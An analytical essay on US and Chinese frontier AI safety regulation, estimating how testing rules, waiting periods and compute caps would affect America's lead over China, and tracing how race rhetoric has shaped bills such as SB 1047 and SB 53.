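No American law yet requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. California and New York have passed laws that require companies to publish their safety policies and report accidents. Congress is considering much stricter rules, and in June 2026 the federal government forced two models off the market without any new law. These measures differ so much that no single figure can describe how much safety regulation would reduce the American lead.

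### From disclosure to approval

In rough order of strictness, these were the main rules and proposals in early December 2026:

| Rule or proposal | What a developer must do | Can the government stop a release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety policy and test results, report serious incidents | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No | Applies from January 2027 |
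| Federal access framework | Show the government a model up to 30 days before release | Officially no | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Undergo evaluation by independent organisations | Yes, if a model is dangerous | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before every release of an advanced model | Yes | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Admit government evaluators, meet federal standards, obey limits on growth in capabilities | Yes | Discussion draft |
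| Amodei's plan | Admit evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Yes, after a set procedure | Essay |

SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must explain how they test for catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incident reports. Scott Wiener, the California senator behind SB 53, took its "trust, but verify" approach from a working group the governor convened, according to his press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

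An executive order of June 2026 sets the federal framework and disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats this arrangement as licensing in practice. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

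The three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest because it alone would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, in mid-2028 at the earliest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive during 2027. If they are right, the limit on capability growth would take effect after the automation it was meant to control.

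Dario Amodei's plan would let states go further than the federal law, and it would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages and agrees with them. A month earlier, in October, Anthropic was circulating a less ambitious draft bill to lawmakers, and it leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop.

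### Alexander's 1% and Krishnan's reply

Scott Alexander's calculation covers only the milder rules. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test published models, at $5 million and $15 million. A large company pays higher salaries, so he assumed it would spend $25 million on the same work. He expected the next generation of training runs to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would cost at most a thousandth as much.

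He raised the figure to 1% to cover staff and delay, then added another 1% for outside audits and location checks on chips, which he expects campaigners to ask for next. With the total at 2%, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could train one about 9.8 times the size.

Astral Codex Ten published that essay in 2025, before any of the three current bills existed. Tests would be a little larger share of the cost of a smaller training run. If the run cost $6 billion, $25 million of tests would be 0.4% of the cost, or about a day of growth.

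Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of Alexander's premises but rejects the conclusion. A company can add up the cost of safety rules in this way only if safety work is separate from everything else, and he thinks no organisation works like that. He has in mind burdens such as waiting for approvals. Mitchell, writing from a libertarian point of view, argues in *The Hidden Impact of Government Delays* that such burdens are hard to see because nobody can point to the product that a company never started.

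He also thinks the answer depends on which future the rules are meant for, and he lists five uncertainties: how fast AI takes off, how hard it is to align, how many companies have it, how much rules slow them and how soon China catches up. With four possible values for each, there are 1,024 combinations. Alexander is right in some of them, such as those where AI improves slowly and rules never touch the companies that apply it. If AI can improve itself and the race is close, every month matters, so a rule that slows research could be disastrous.

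The formula that converts costs into time gives very different results for the two positions. These figures assume that frontier compute grows fivefold a year:

| Assumption | Delay after one year | Delay after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 1% to training costs | 2 days | 2 days |
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 4 to 5 days | 4 to 5 days |
| Ten rules each add 10% to training costs | 7 months | 7 months |
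| Rules make research 2.5% slower | 9 days | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Rules make research 10% slower | 5 weeks | 6 months |

The third row comes from Alexander, who asks what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and ten such rules were adopted. By the formula, this would use up the whole average American lead. He answers that chip exports matter far more, which is true but gives no reason to accept ten such rules. The essay is persuasive about SB 53 and the RAISE Act but much less so about later rules.

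Nobody has measured the slowdown that Krishnan expects, and a METR study of Anthropic shows how hard it would be to detect from a company's overall progress. METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues report that the researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. SB 53 took effect during the year before the study, so it did not cripple the company, but a 10% slowdown would be too small to detect within a range that wide.

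Better evidence would have to come from the companies' daily work. Amodei wants to place evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the access that employees have. They could record how long experiments and finished models wait for safety reviews, how many projects staff abandon because of the reviews, and whether the reviews find any problems. Alexander is right if most reviews run alongside other work and add only a few days to a release, while Krishnan is right if researchers regularly wait for permission to run ordinary experiments. The start of the RAISE Act in January allows a before-and-after comparison, but the New York law requires so little beyond SB 53 that a small effect there would not help predict the SAFE AI Act's effect.

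### Delays that have already happened, and modelled ones

The Commerce Department kept Anthropic's two models off the market for 19 days, about 9% of a seven-month lead. The lead probably shrank by less than 19 days, because taking a model away from customers reduces sales but slows research only if the company's own staff also lose access. The harm to trust may last longer. A foreign bank that has built its software on a closed American model now knows that the US government can cut off access at short notice, which makes an open-weight Chinese model look safer than it did.

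*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining by six weeks and moved over 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety projects. It also reports that the AI Futures Project thinks the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Investors did not seem worried, as the share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). However, a single day's trading is weak evidence, and Anthropic had been public for only 11 days.

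A wait before a new model can help with research slows AI development far more. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because each late model also delays its successor.

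Gould and Bostock consider this delay too short. Amodei had written in September that pacing might provide "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait produces 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait only 2.1. A one-year delay would therefore require a wait of about six months, or longer if the ratio keeps falling.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, that independent auditors check the figures, and that no company spend more than 15% on making its models more capable. In their example, a company that now spends 64% on this would move the excess to serving customers and to safety research, so it need not lose revenue. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion,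 the point at which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

### Ways that safety rules could help the American lead

Alexander thinks it is too early to say whether safety rules would slow the United States relative to China at all. One reason is that the rules could help prevent theft. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased model weights, and stricter rules could require them to protect the weights. A rule that causes a two-day delay makes up for it if it lowers the chance of losing a seven-month lead to theft by about a percentage point.

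Krishnan objects that companies already guard their weights, which are worth billions to them, and that Chinese progress does not seem to come from stealing them. He is right about the public evidence. The duty in SB 53 is also weak, since a company can publish a description of its defences without having good ones. None of the measures in force would clearly stop a determined state from stealing the weights.

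Tracking chips would help against smuggling, and smuggled chips have provided a good part of China's compute. Many people who worry about AI safety want chips to report their location because any future agreement to limit training would require it. Location reporting would also make it harder for smugglers to move chips through third countries. But tracking helps only if somebody acts on it, and Astral Codex Ten puts the budget of BIS, the bureau that would have to act, at about $50 million a year for chips. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is renting it. Congress could require tracking without passing any rule on frontier models, so the benefit of tracking is a weak argument for the rest of a safety package.

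Followers who copy also slow down when the leader does. If American companies release weaker models, or release them later, Chinese developers have less to distil and fewer successes to imitate. How much this matters depends on the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying, which nobody knows. Chinese developers can also learn from each other's open-weight models, and the evidence suggests distillation has saved them less than three months.

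Alexander's last argument is that a safety rule could save developers time overall by making a disaster less likely. If a terrorist group used AI to make a handful of people ill, or faulty AI code brought down a few websites, governments might react as they did to aviation after the attacks of September 2001. Suppose the reaction set American developers back six months. A rule that delayed them by two days would then be worth having if it cut the chance of a disaster by a little over one percentage point.

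Krishnan answers that rules tend to accumulate anyway, and the events of June 2026 partly support him. SB 53 had been in force for five months, but the Commerce Department still acted abruptly. The accident might also come from a Chinese open-weight model, which American testing would not have caught. Congress might well respond by regulating American companies.

### What China requires

China's main rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, have been in force since August 2023 and cover services offered to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to 90% of those they sample. The model must also refuse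 at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-made text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

China's rules are stricter than California's when a model is released, but less strict before then. A Californian developer can release a model once it has published its report, whereas a Chinese developer must first satisfy officials. Most of the Chinese tests concern political and social content, and a company can often fix failures with filters and some retraining. China's 2023 measures exempt models that a company or research institute uses only internally, while California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their own internal use.

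Registration may make the American lead look slightly larger than it is. Estimates of the lag compare release dates, so they include any time a finished Chinese model spends with the regulator. Three weeks of review would account for a tenth of the average lag, but the actual share is probably smaller because a developer can publish weights for users abroad without opening a service in China.

The MONITOR Act would bring the United States closer to China's practice of approving models before release, though its tests would look for different dangers. If American approval took three weeks, about as long as registration in China now takes, developers in the two countries would face about the same delay. Waiting periods and compute caps would burden only American developers, because China's rules on generative AI don't limit which models a company may use for its own research.

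### How long a lead could pay for a one-sided slowdown

A country that slows down by itself can keep going until its rival draws level. Suppose that American companies are L months ahead, and that a share k of Chinese progress comes from copying them and would slow in step with them. Before Chinese models caught up, the slowdown could delay American AI by

L / (1 − k)

months. The answer is the same whether American companies stop completely or run at half speed for twice as long, because at half speed the gap also closes half as fast.

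| American lead | No copying | A quarter of Chinese progress is copied | Half is copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

A 60-day wait would cause four months of delay, which would cut a seven-month American lead to three months if Chinese developers copied nothing. Larsen and Dean's cap would cause a year of delay. With a seven-month lead, American companies could slow down that much alone and stay ahead only if more than about 40% of Chinese progress depended on them. For a five-year slowdown, that share would have to be almost 90%.

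Few governments would want to reach these limits. Someone who thinks the race has a finish line would not give up the last month of the lead, while someone who doubts it might accept falling behind for a while. The lead could also change during a slowdown. Washington could widen it by closing the routes through which Chinese developers get smuggled and rented chips, which is Amodei's answer to the objection about China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

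Amodei still opposes a pause, because he refuses to let "authoritarian states" build powerful AI first and believes that careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks Amodei underestimates the problem. He expects that learning to align superintelligence will take many years, far longer than any American lead would allow, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. The two disagree mainly about how long alignment research will take, and neither has more than his own judgement to go on.

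### What a joint slowdown would need

If China slowed down equally, the lead would stay the same. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would slow research, make AI companies disclose more and spread power across more companies and countries.

The parties to such a deal would need to be able to detect each other's cheating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research without restricting today's applications. Verification is central to their design because the two governments do not trust each other.

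Satellite images would not be enough to show exactly how much computing power a site has, or whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site is almost four times its lowest. Inspectors would need to enter the buildings, or the chips would have to report their own activity.

A limit on training runs would also weaken every year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about 3.5-fold a year, so a model that needed three times the permitted compute when the treaty began would fit under the limit within 12 months. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms. Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre because a few dozen people can do it on ordinary-looking computers.

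China also needs a reason to sign. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so Beijing might ask for chips in return, and supplying them would reduce the American advantage in compute. Alexander argues that American caution would strengthen the people in China who want more caution there. Officials in Beijing could equally see an American slowdown as a chance to catch up, especially if it began before any agreement.

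In July employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for the ability to pace development. Don't Worry About the Vase's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's reply that the world will at some point need to pace AI if it accelerates enough. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline helps after an accident, but it does not let either government count the other's training runs.

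### The costs under the five questions

Frontier developers have plenty of money for testing but are short of time, both their researchers' hours and months on the calendar. Tests that cost $25 million therefore hardly matter to them, while a rule that stops a company from using a new model in its own research for two months takes time it cannot buy back. Disclosure laws also apply to any large Chinese developer that sells in California or New York, but waiting periods and compute caps bind only companies that American inspectors can visit.

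| Rule | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| Tests and disclosure add 1% to training costs | 2 days shorter |
| Government sees each model 30 days before release | Products up to 30 days later, research almost unaffected |
| 14-day wait before research use | Up to 5 weeks shorter |
| 60-day wait before research use | Up to 4 months shorter |
| 15% cap on compute for more capable models | Up to 12 months shorter |
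| Required security prevents one theft of the best model | 7 months saved |

The figures for waits and caps assume that Chinese developers copy nothing. They also come from a single model of how AI will speed up research, and would be much smaller if the speedup were less than the model's builders expect.

A waiting period sets a country back further as AI does more of the research, so the same law could do almost no harm to the American position in 2026 but substantial harm in 2028. China could cancel the effect by adopting similar rules, but it has no need to hurry while the American rules slow only the United States.

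The leading companies already do much of what the state laws require. They tested their models before SB 53, and Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators before any law required them. Such laws mostly affect developers that would otherwise have done less, so both their burden and their benefit are small. A required 60-day wait would change the leading companies' behavior more. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself, and a company that waited much longer while its American rivals did not would fall behind them first. The law would therefore cause almost all of the delay and of any resulting safety gain.

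## How the race argument affects safety regulation

Testing and disclosure rules would shorten the United States' lead by about two days, while a long waiting period could shorten it by months. Opponents cite the race with China against both. Critics of the race argument say it has therefore blocked or undone safety rules that would barely reduce the U.S. lead. To prove this, they would have to find rules that governments would have adopted, or kept, if nobody had mentioned China.

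### How talk of a race could displace rules

Race talk can influence which problems officials work on. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff found that the emerging American AI agenda drew far more on economic and geopolitical problems than on social and ethical ones, and that broad statements about ethics often led to no specific measures. But Schiff also gives explanations unrelated to China, such as the technical difficulty of carrying out proposals and the limited powers of agencies.

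The race argument can also make caution look disloyal. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI rules at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. A senator with a safe seat can ignore such attacks more easily than one in a close contest.

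The race argument gives companies a reason to oppose proposed rules and to refuse requests to slow down voluntarily. In 2025, the American Edge Project ran television and Facebook advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge. Leading the Future, a political fund started by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that, in its words, "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

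Race talk can weaken negotiations, because each government expects the other to use any agreement to catch up. Abiri argues that race talk reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. After the Sanders panel, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was another country setting the global standard. But around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

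### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the logic behind the race argument before there were any frontier models to regulate. It describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

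A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, which is a lot if μ is 2 and very little if μ is 20.

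The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

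s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the result is above 1, every team takes full precautions. The paper derives similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
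| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

More information about rivals usually raises the risk too. When every team knows where it stands, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e, so it takes few precautions in a close race. Public rankings of models put today's developers near this full-information case, the bottom row of the table. But if skill (μ) and enmity are both low, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With two teams, μ at 1 and e at 0.5, the risk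 is 42% in the first case and 56% in the second.

The model represents race talk as enmity (e), meaning how bad each team thinks the other's victory would be. Two teams that know each other's position run a 23% risk of disaster if e is 0.5, and a 42% risk if each comes to believe the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The same formula also supports people who take the race seriously, because a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions. This is close to Dario Amodei's case for combining tighter chip controls with a slower pace at home.

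The model also shows why a common rule can help. In the simplest case, all teams choose the same level of safety, so a rule that raised everyone's level to 1 would remove the risk without changing any team's chance of winning. A rule for only one team would lower that team's score, which is the objection made in the race argument.

How far this applies to the United States and China depends on who the teams are. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If he is right, those companies would still be under pressure to cut corners without Chinese competition, and a national rule would relieve much of that pressure.

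The paper's model leaves out a good deal, some of which is acknowledged in footnotes. Teams choose once instead of reacting to each other over years, they are all equally hostile to one another, and nobody copies the leader. Coming second is worth nothing, so the model fits a race with a finish line much better than an ordinary rivalry. It also leaves out governments, as readers pointed out in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*. They also noted that a team may need some safety work to build an AI that functions at all. More seriously, every precaution in the model slows a team down by the same amount. If a test takes two days and the leader is seven months ahead, the team has almost no reason to skip it. By the model's own logic, competition should threaten long waiting periods much more than short tests.

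### The campaign against SB 1047

SB 1047 was the first American bill to require safety tests before the release of powerful models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required safety plans and outside auditors. California's attorney general could have sought fines of 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or asked a court to shut the model down. The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9 in 2024.

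Opponents used the argument about China more with the public than with the bill's sponsor. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In a long letter to the sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) mentioned that Chinese companies were catching up, but most of the letter raised other objections. The firm said that the cost threshold would soon cover start-ups, that executives would risk perjury charges when they certified a model's risks, and that the bill favoured closed models over open ones and violated the Constitution.

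OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the federal government should handle national security risks, and that a clear federal framework would help the country keep its advantage over China. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of his California AI safety bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI cited President Biden's AI order as evidence of federal action. Biden's successor revoked that order five months after OpenAI's letter.

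Other opponents of SB 1047 made arguments that did not depend on competition with China. The trade group NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) cited Europe as a warning. The researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun also opposed the bill, and Fortune (2024) lists a gain for China as one of several objections, along with vague language and the burden on small developers.

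Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) never mentions China. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic uses without considering whether the model was used in a risky setting. He added that a California-only approach might well be justified, which is the opposite of OpenAI's position.

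The bill's supporters do not believe Newsom. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous sources from their side, says that nobody else wanted to regulate small models more strictly. It points instead to wealthy donors, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had spent $200,000 helping Newsom survive a recall election, and to Nancy Pelosi's opposition. This account is partisan and does not prove there was a bargain, but lobbying by people to whom a governor owes favours is a plausible cause of his veto.

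The race argument may have helped Newsom to veto a popular bill by giving other Democrats a respectable reason to oppose it, but there is no evidence that it decided the matter. California still got regulation a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53, which requires disclosure but leaves out the vetoed bill's provisions for auditors and the power to shut down a model.

### The revocation of Biden's order and the Paris summit

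President Trump promised to revoke Biden's order more than a year before the release of DeepSeek's R1, which David Sacks cited to defend the revocation in January 2025. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump linked the promised revocation to a ban on using AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). In their July 2024 platform, Republicans complained that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

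The replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Trump, 2025), opens with American leadership and then calls for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Adam Thierer, who supports preemption, offered another explanation for the revocation in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*. He thought Biden had politicised the subject by issuing a 110-page order without Congress and derailed legislation that both parties might have supported. Party politics explains the revocation better than competition with China does. DeepSeek's success later made the revocation easier to defend and probably made it harder to call for restoring Biden's order.

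Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and warned allies against working with authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance and propaganda. The Biden administration had signed declarations on AI safety at two earlier summits, in Britain and South Korea. The Trump administration did not sign the Paris declaration, though China did.

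Vance's warning about regulation was aimed largely at European rules that American companies dislike, so commercial interest would be enough to explain it. Britain did not sign either, complaining that the text was too vague about governance and national security. The race argument therefore explains only part of what happened in Paris, but it matters more to what followed. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a political freeze in which the two governments did not coordinate on rules, standards or enforcement, while researchers continued to cooperate. In March 2026, members of the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI.

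### Replies to the September call for a slowdown

The best evidence that the race argument displaces safety regulation comes from September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies asked for a slower pace. Until then, opponents of regulation could say they were protecting those companies. The day after Amodei published his call, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

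The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said he wanted "some guardrails" but feared losing the edge over China, which he called a national security threat. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium for the same reason and said AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. Bessent wanted companies to answer for what they build, provided the country stayed ahead.

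Other replies had little to do with China. Sacks told the chief executives that they set the pace themselves and could agree not to build superintelligence. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, called for decisive action to slow development, but neither he nor Johnson said what Congress should do. Trump had backed data centres all year while candidates from both parties avoided them. Congress had failed for years to pass even narrow rules for technology companies. With an election seven weeks away, Republican leaders had reasons to put off a difficult law regardless of what China was doing.

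The race argument, which was at least the reason the president and the Speaker gave in public, seems to have ruled out a pause but not regulation. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Meanwhile the White House was pressing for outside safety audits, and Congress was considering bills with a power to block dangerous models. The race argument now mainly limits how strict a rule may be.

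### What voters and legislators say

No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing about a race with China lowers support for AI regulation. The closest is *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2018 survey experiment by GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford. All respondents read that an AI arms race was beginning, and some then read a further message. Everyone then rated two statements, one supporting more military investment in AI and the other supporting cooperation with China, including common safety standards. The sample was 2,000 Americans, about 500 for each version, according to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*.

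| Extra message | Effect on support for military investment | Effect on support for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The United States must invest heavily to stay ahead of China | little | little |
| The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | 27% lower | little |
| The same risk, with an appeal to common humanity | little | little |

The message closest to the race argument had almost no effect. But all respondents had first read a paragraph about an arms race, so the experiment could not measure that paragraph's effect. Agreement with the statement about competing with China was almost unrelated to agreement with the one about cooperating with it (a correlation of −0.05), and many people saw no conflict between the two.

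A field experiment with politicians gave a similar result. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes emails about AI sent to the offices of about 7,300 state legislators in late 2021. Some emails stressed competition between the United States and China, and others stressed social harm, such as the arrest of an innocent man after a face recognition error. Emails that told a story drew 30% more engagement than ones that only described the organisation that sent them, and emails about competition did no better than those about social harm. The experiment measured clicks and registrations for an online seminar, not votes, and took place a year before ChatGPT was released.

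Polls are more recent, but they can show only what people say when they face a trade-off:

- In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. A majority chose the rules, as Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports. Republicans were less keen, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. A survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier had a similar result, although most of them also wanted to slow China down.
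- In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. The first group included 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats.
- In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% that it was developing too slowly.
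- RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's view of a race for dominance.

The RAND survey does not contradict the others, because people can want their country to lead in AI and also want AI regulated. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports another poll that found support for regulation, but the coalition of artists' groups that commissioned it campaigns for AI rules.

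Pew also found that Americans were three times as likely to say China was ahead in AI as to say the United States was. People who believe they are losing should be the easiest to persuade with a race argument, yet most of them still want rules. If the argument holds back regulation, it probably does so by persuading officials or giving them an excuse, rather than by changing voters' minds. Poll results can also depend on wording. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of SB 1047, the bill's opponents released a poll that described it in hostile terms. When both sides agreed on the wording, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

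### Rules that the rivalry helped to create

State legislators have continued to pass laws despite the race argument. By March 2026 they had introduced thousands of AI bills, while industry funds spent record amounts opposing candidates who wanted tougher rules, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). Democratic legislators share draft language and information about lobbyists in a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators". The Senate voted almost unanimously to reject the first proposed federal ban on enforcing those laws, although its supporters had used China as a central argument.

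Rivalry has also given the federal government powers that it might not otherwise have. Chip controls are a strict form of AI regulation. The Biden administration's AI Safety Institute continued under the next president as CAISI, without "safety" in its name, and it now evaluates Chinese models as well as American ones. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, it relied on export controls because no safety law gave it that power.

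Safety regulation motivated by rivalry between countries favours tests for hacking and weapons capabilities, which matter to national security, and controls on what foreigners can obtain. It does less for people rejected by a hiring tool, or for researchers who worry that a company will lose control of its own system. The race argument seems to influence which safety rules governments adopt more than whether they adopt any.

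### The effect in China

Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai from some Chinese supporters of safety rules that American race talk weakens them at home. Their opponents can answer any proposal for caution by pointing out that the US government says it wants global dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that the race framing leaves less room for useful policy and engagement.

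China has its own version of the race argument. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance almost entirely to "US-associated actors". He may be right about superintelligence, but Chinese officials have long described AI as a contest between great powers. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused an unnamed developed country of seeking "technological hegemony", and the computer scientist Gao Wen has called AI a "strategic commanding height" in great-power competition.

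Chinese regulators have loosened rules too. The final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a clause on the accuracy of model output, as well as the licensing requirement. Abiri treats this as a parallel to American deregulation. Regulators also had a practical reason to drop the accuracy clause, since every chatbot makes mistakes and none could have complied. They kept the strict controls on political content, which the Communist Party wants for its own reasons.

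The Chinese public does not seem to be an obstacle to regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found the strongest support for regulating AI in China, Britain and the United States. Respondents in China may hesitate to oppose regulation in a survey, but the result gives no sign that people in China or the United States, the two leading countries, want an unregulated race.

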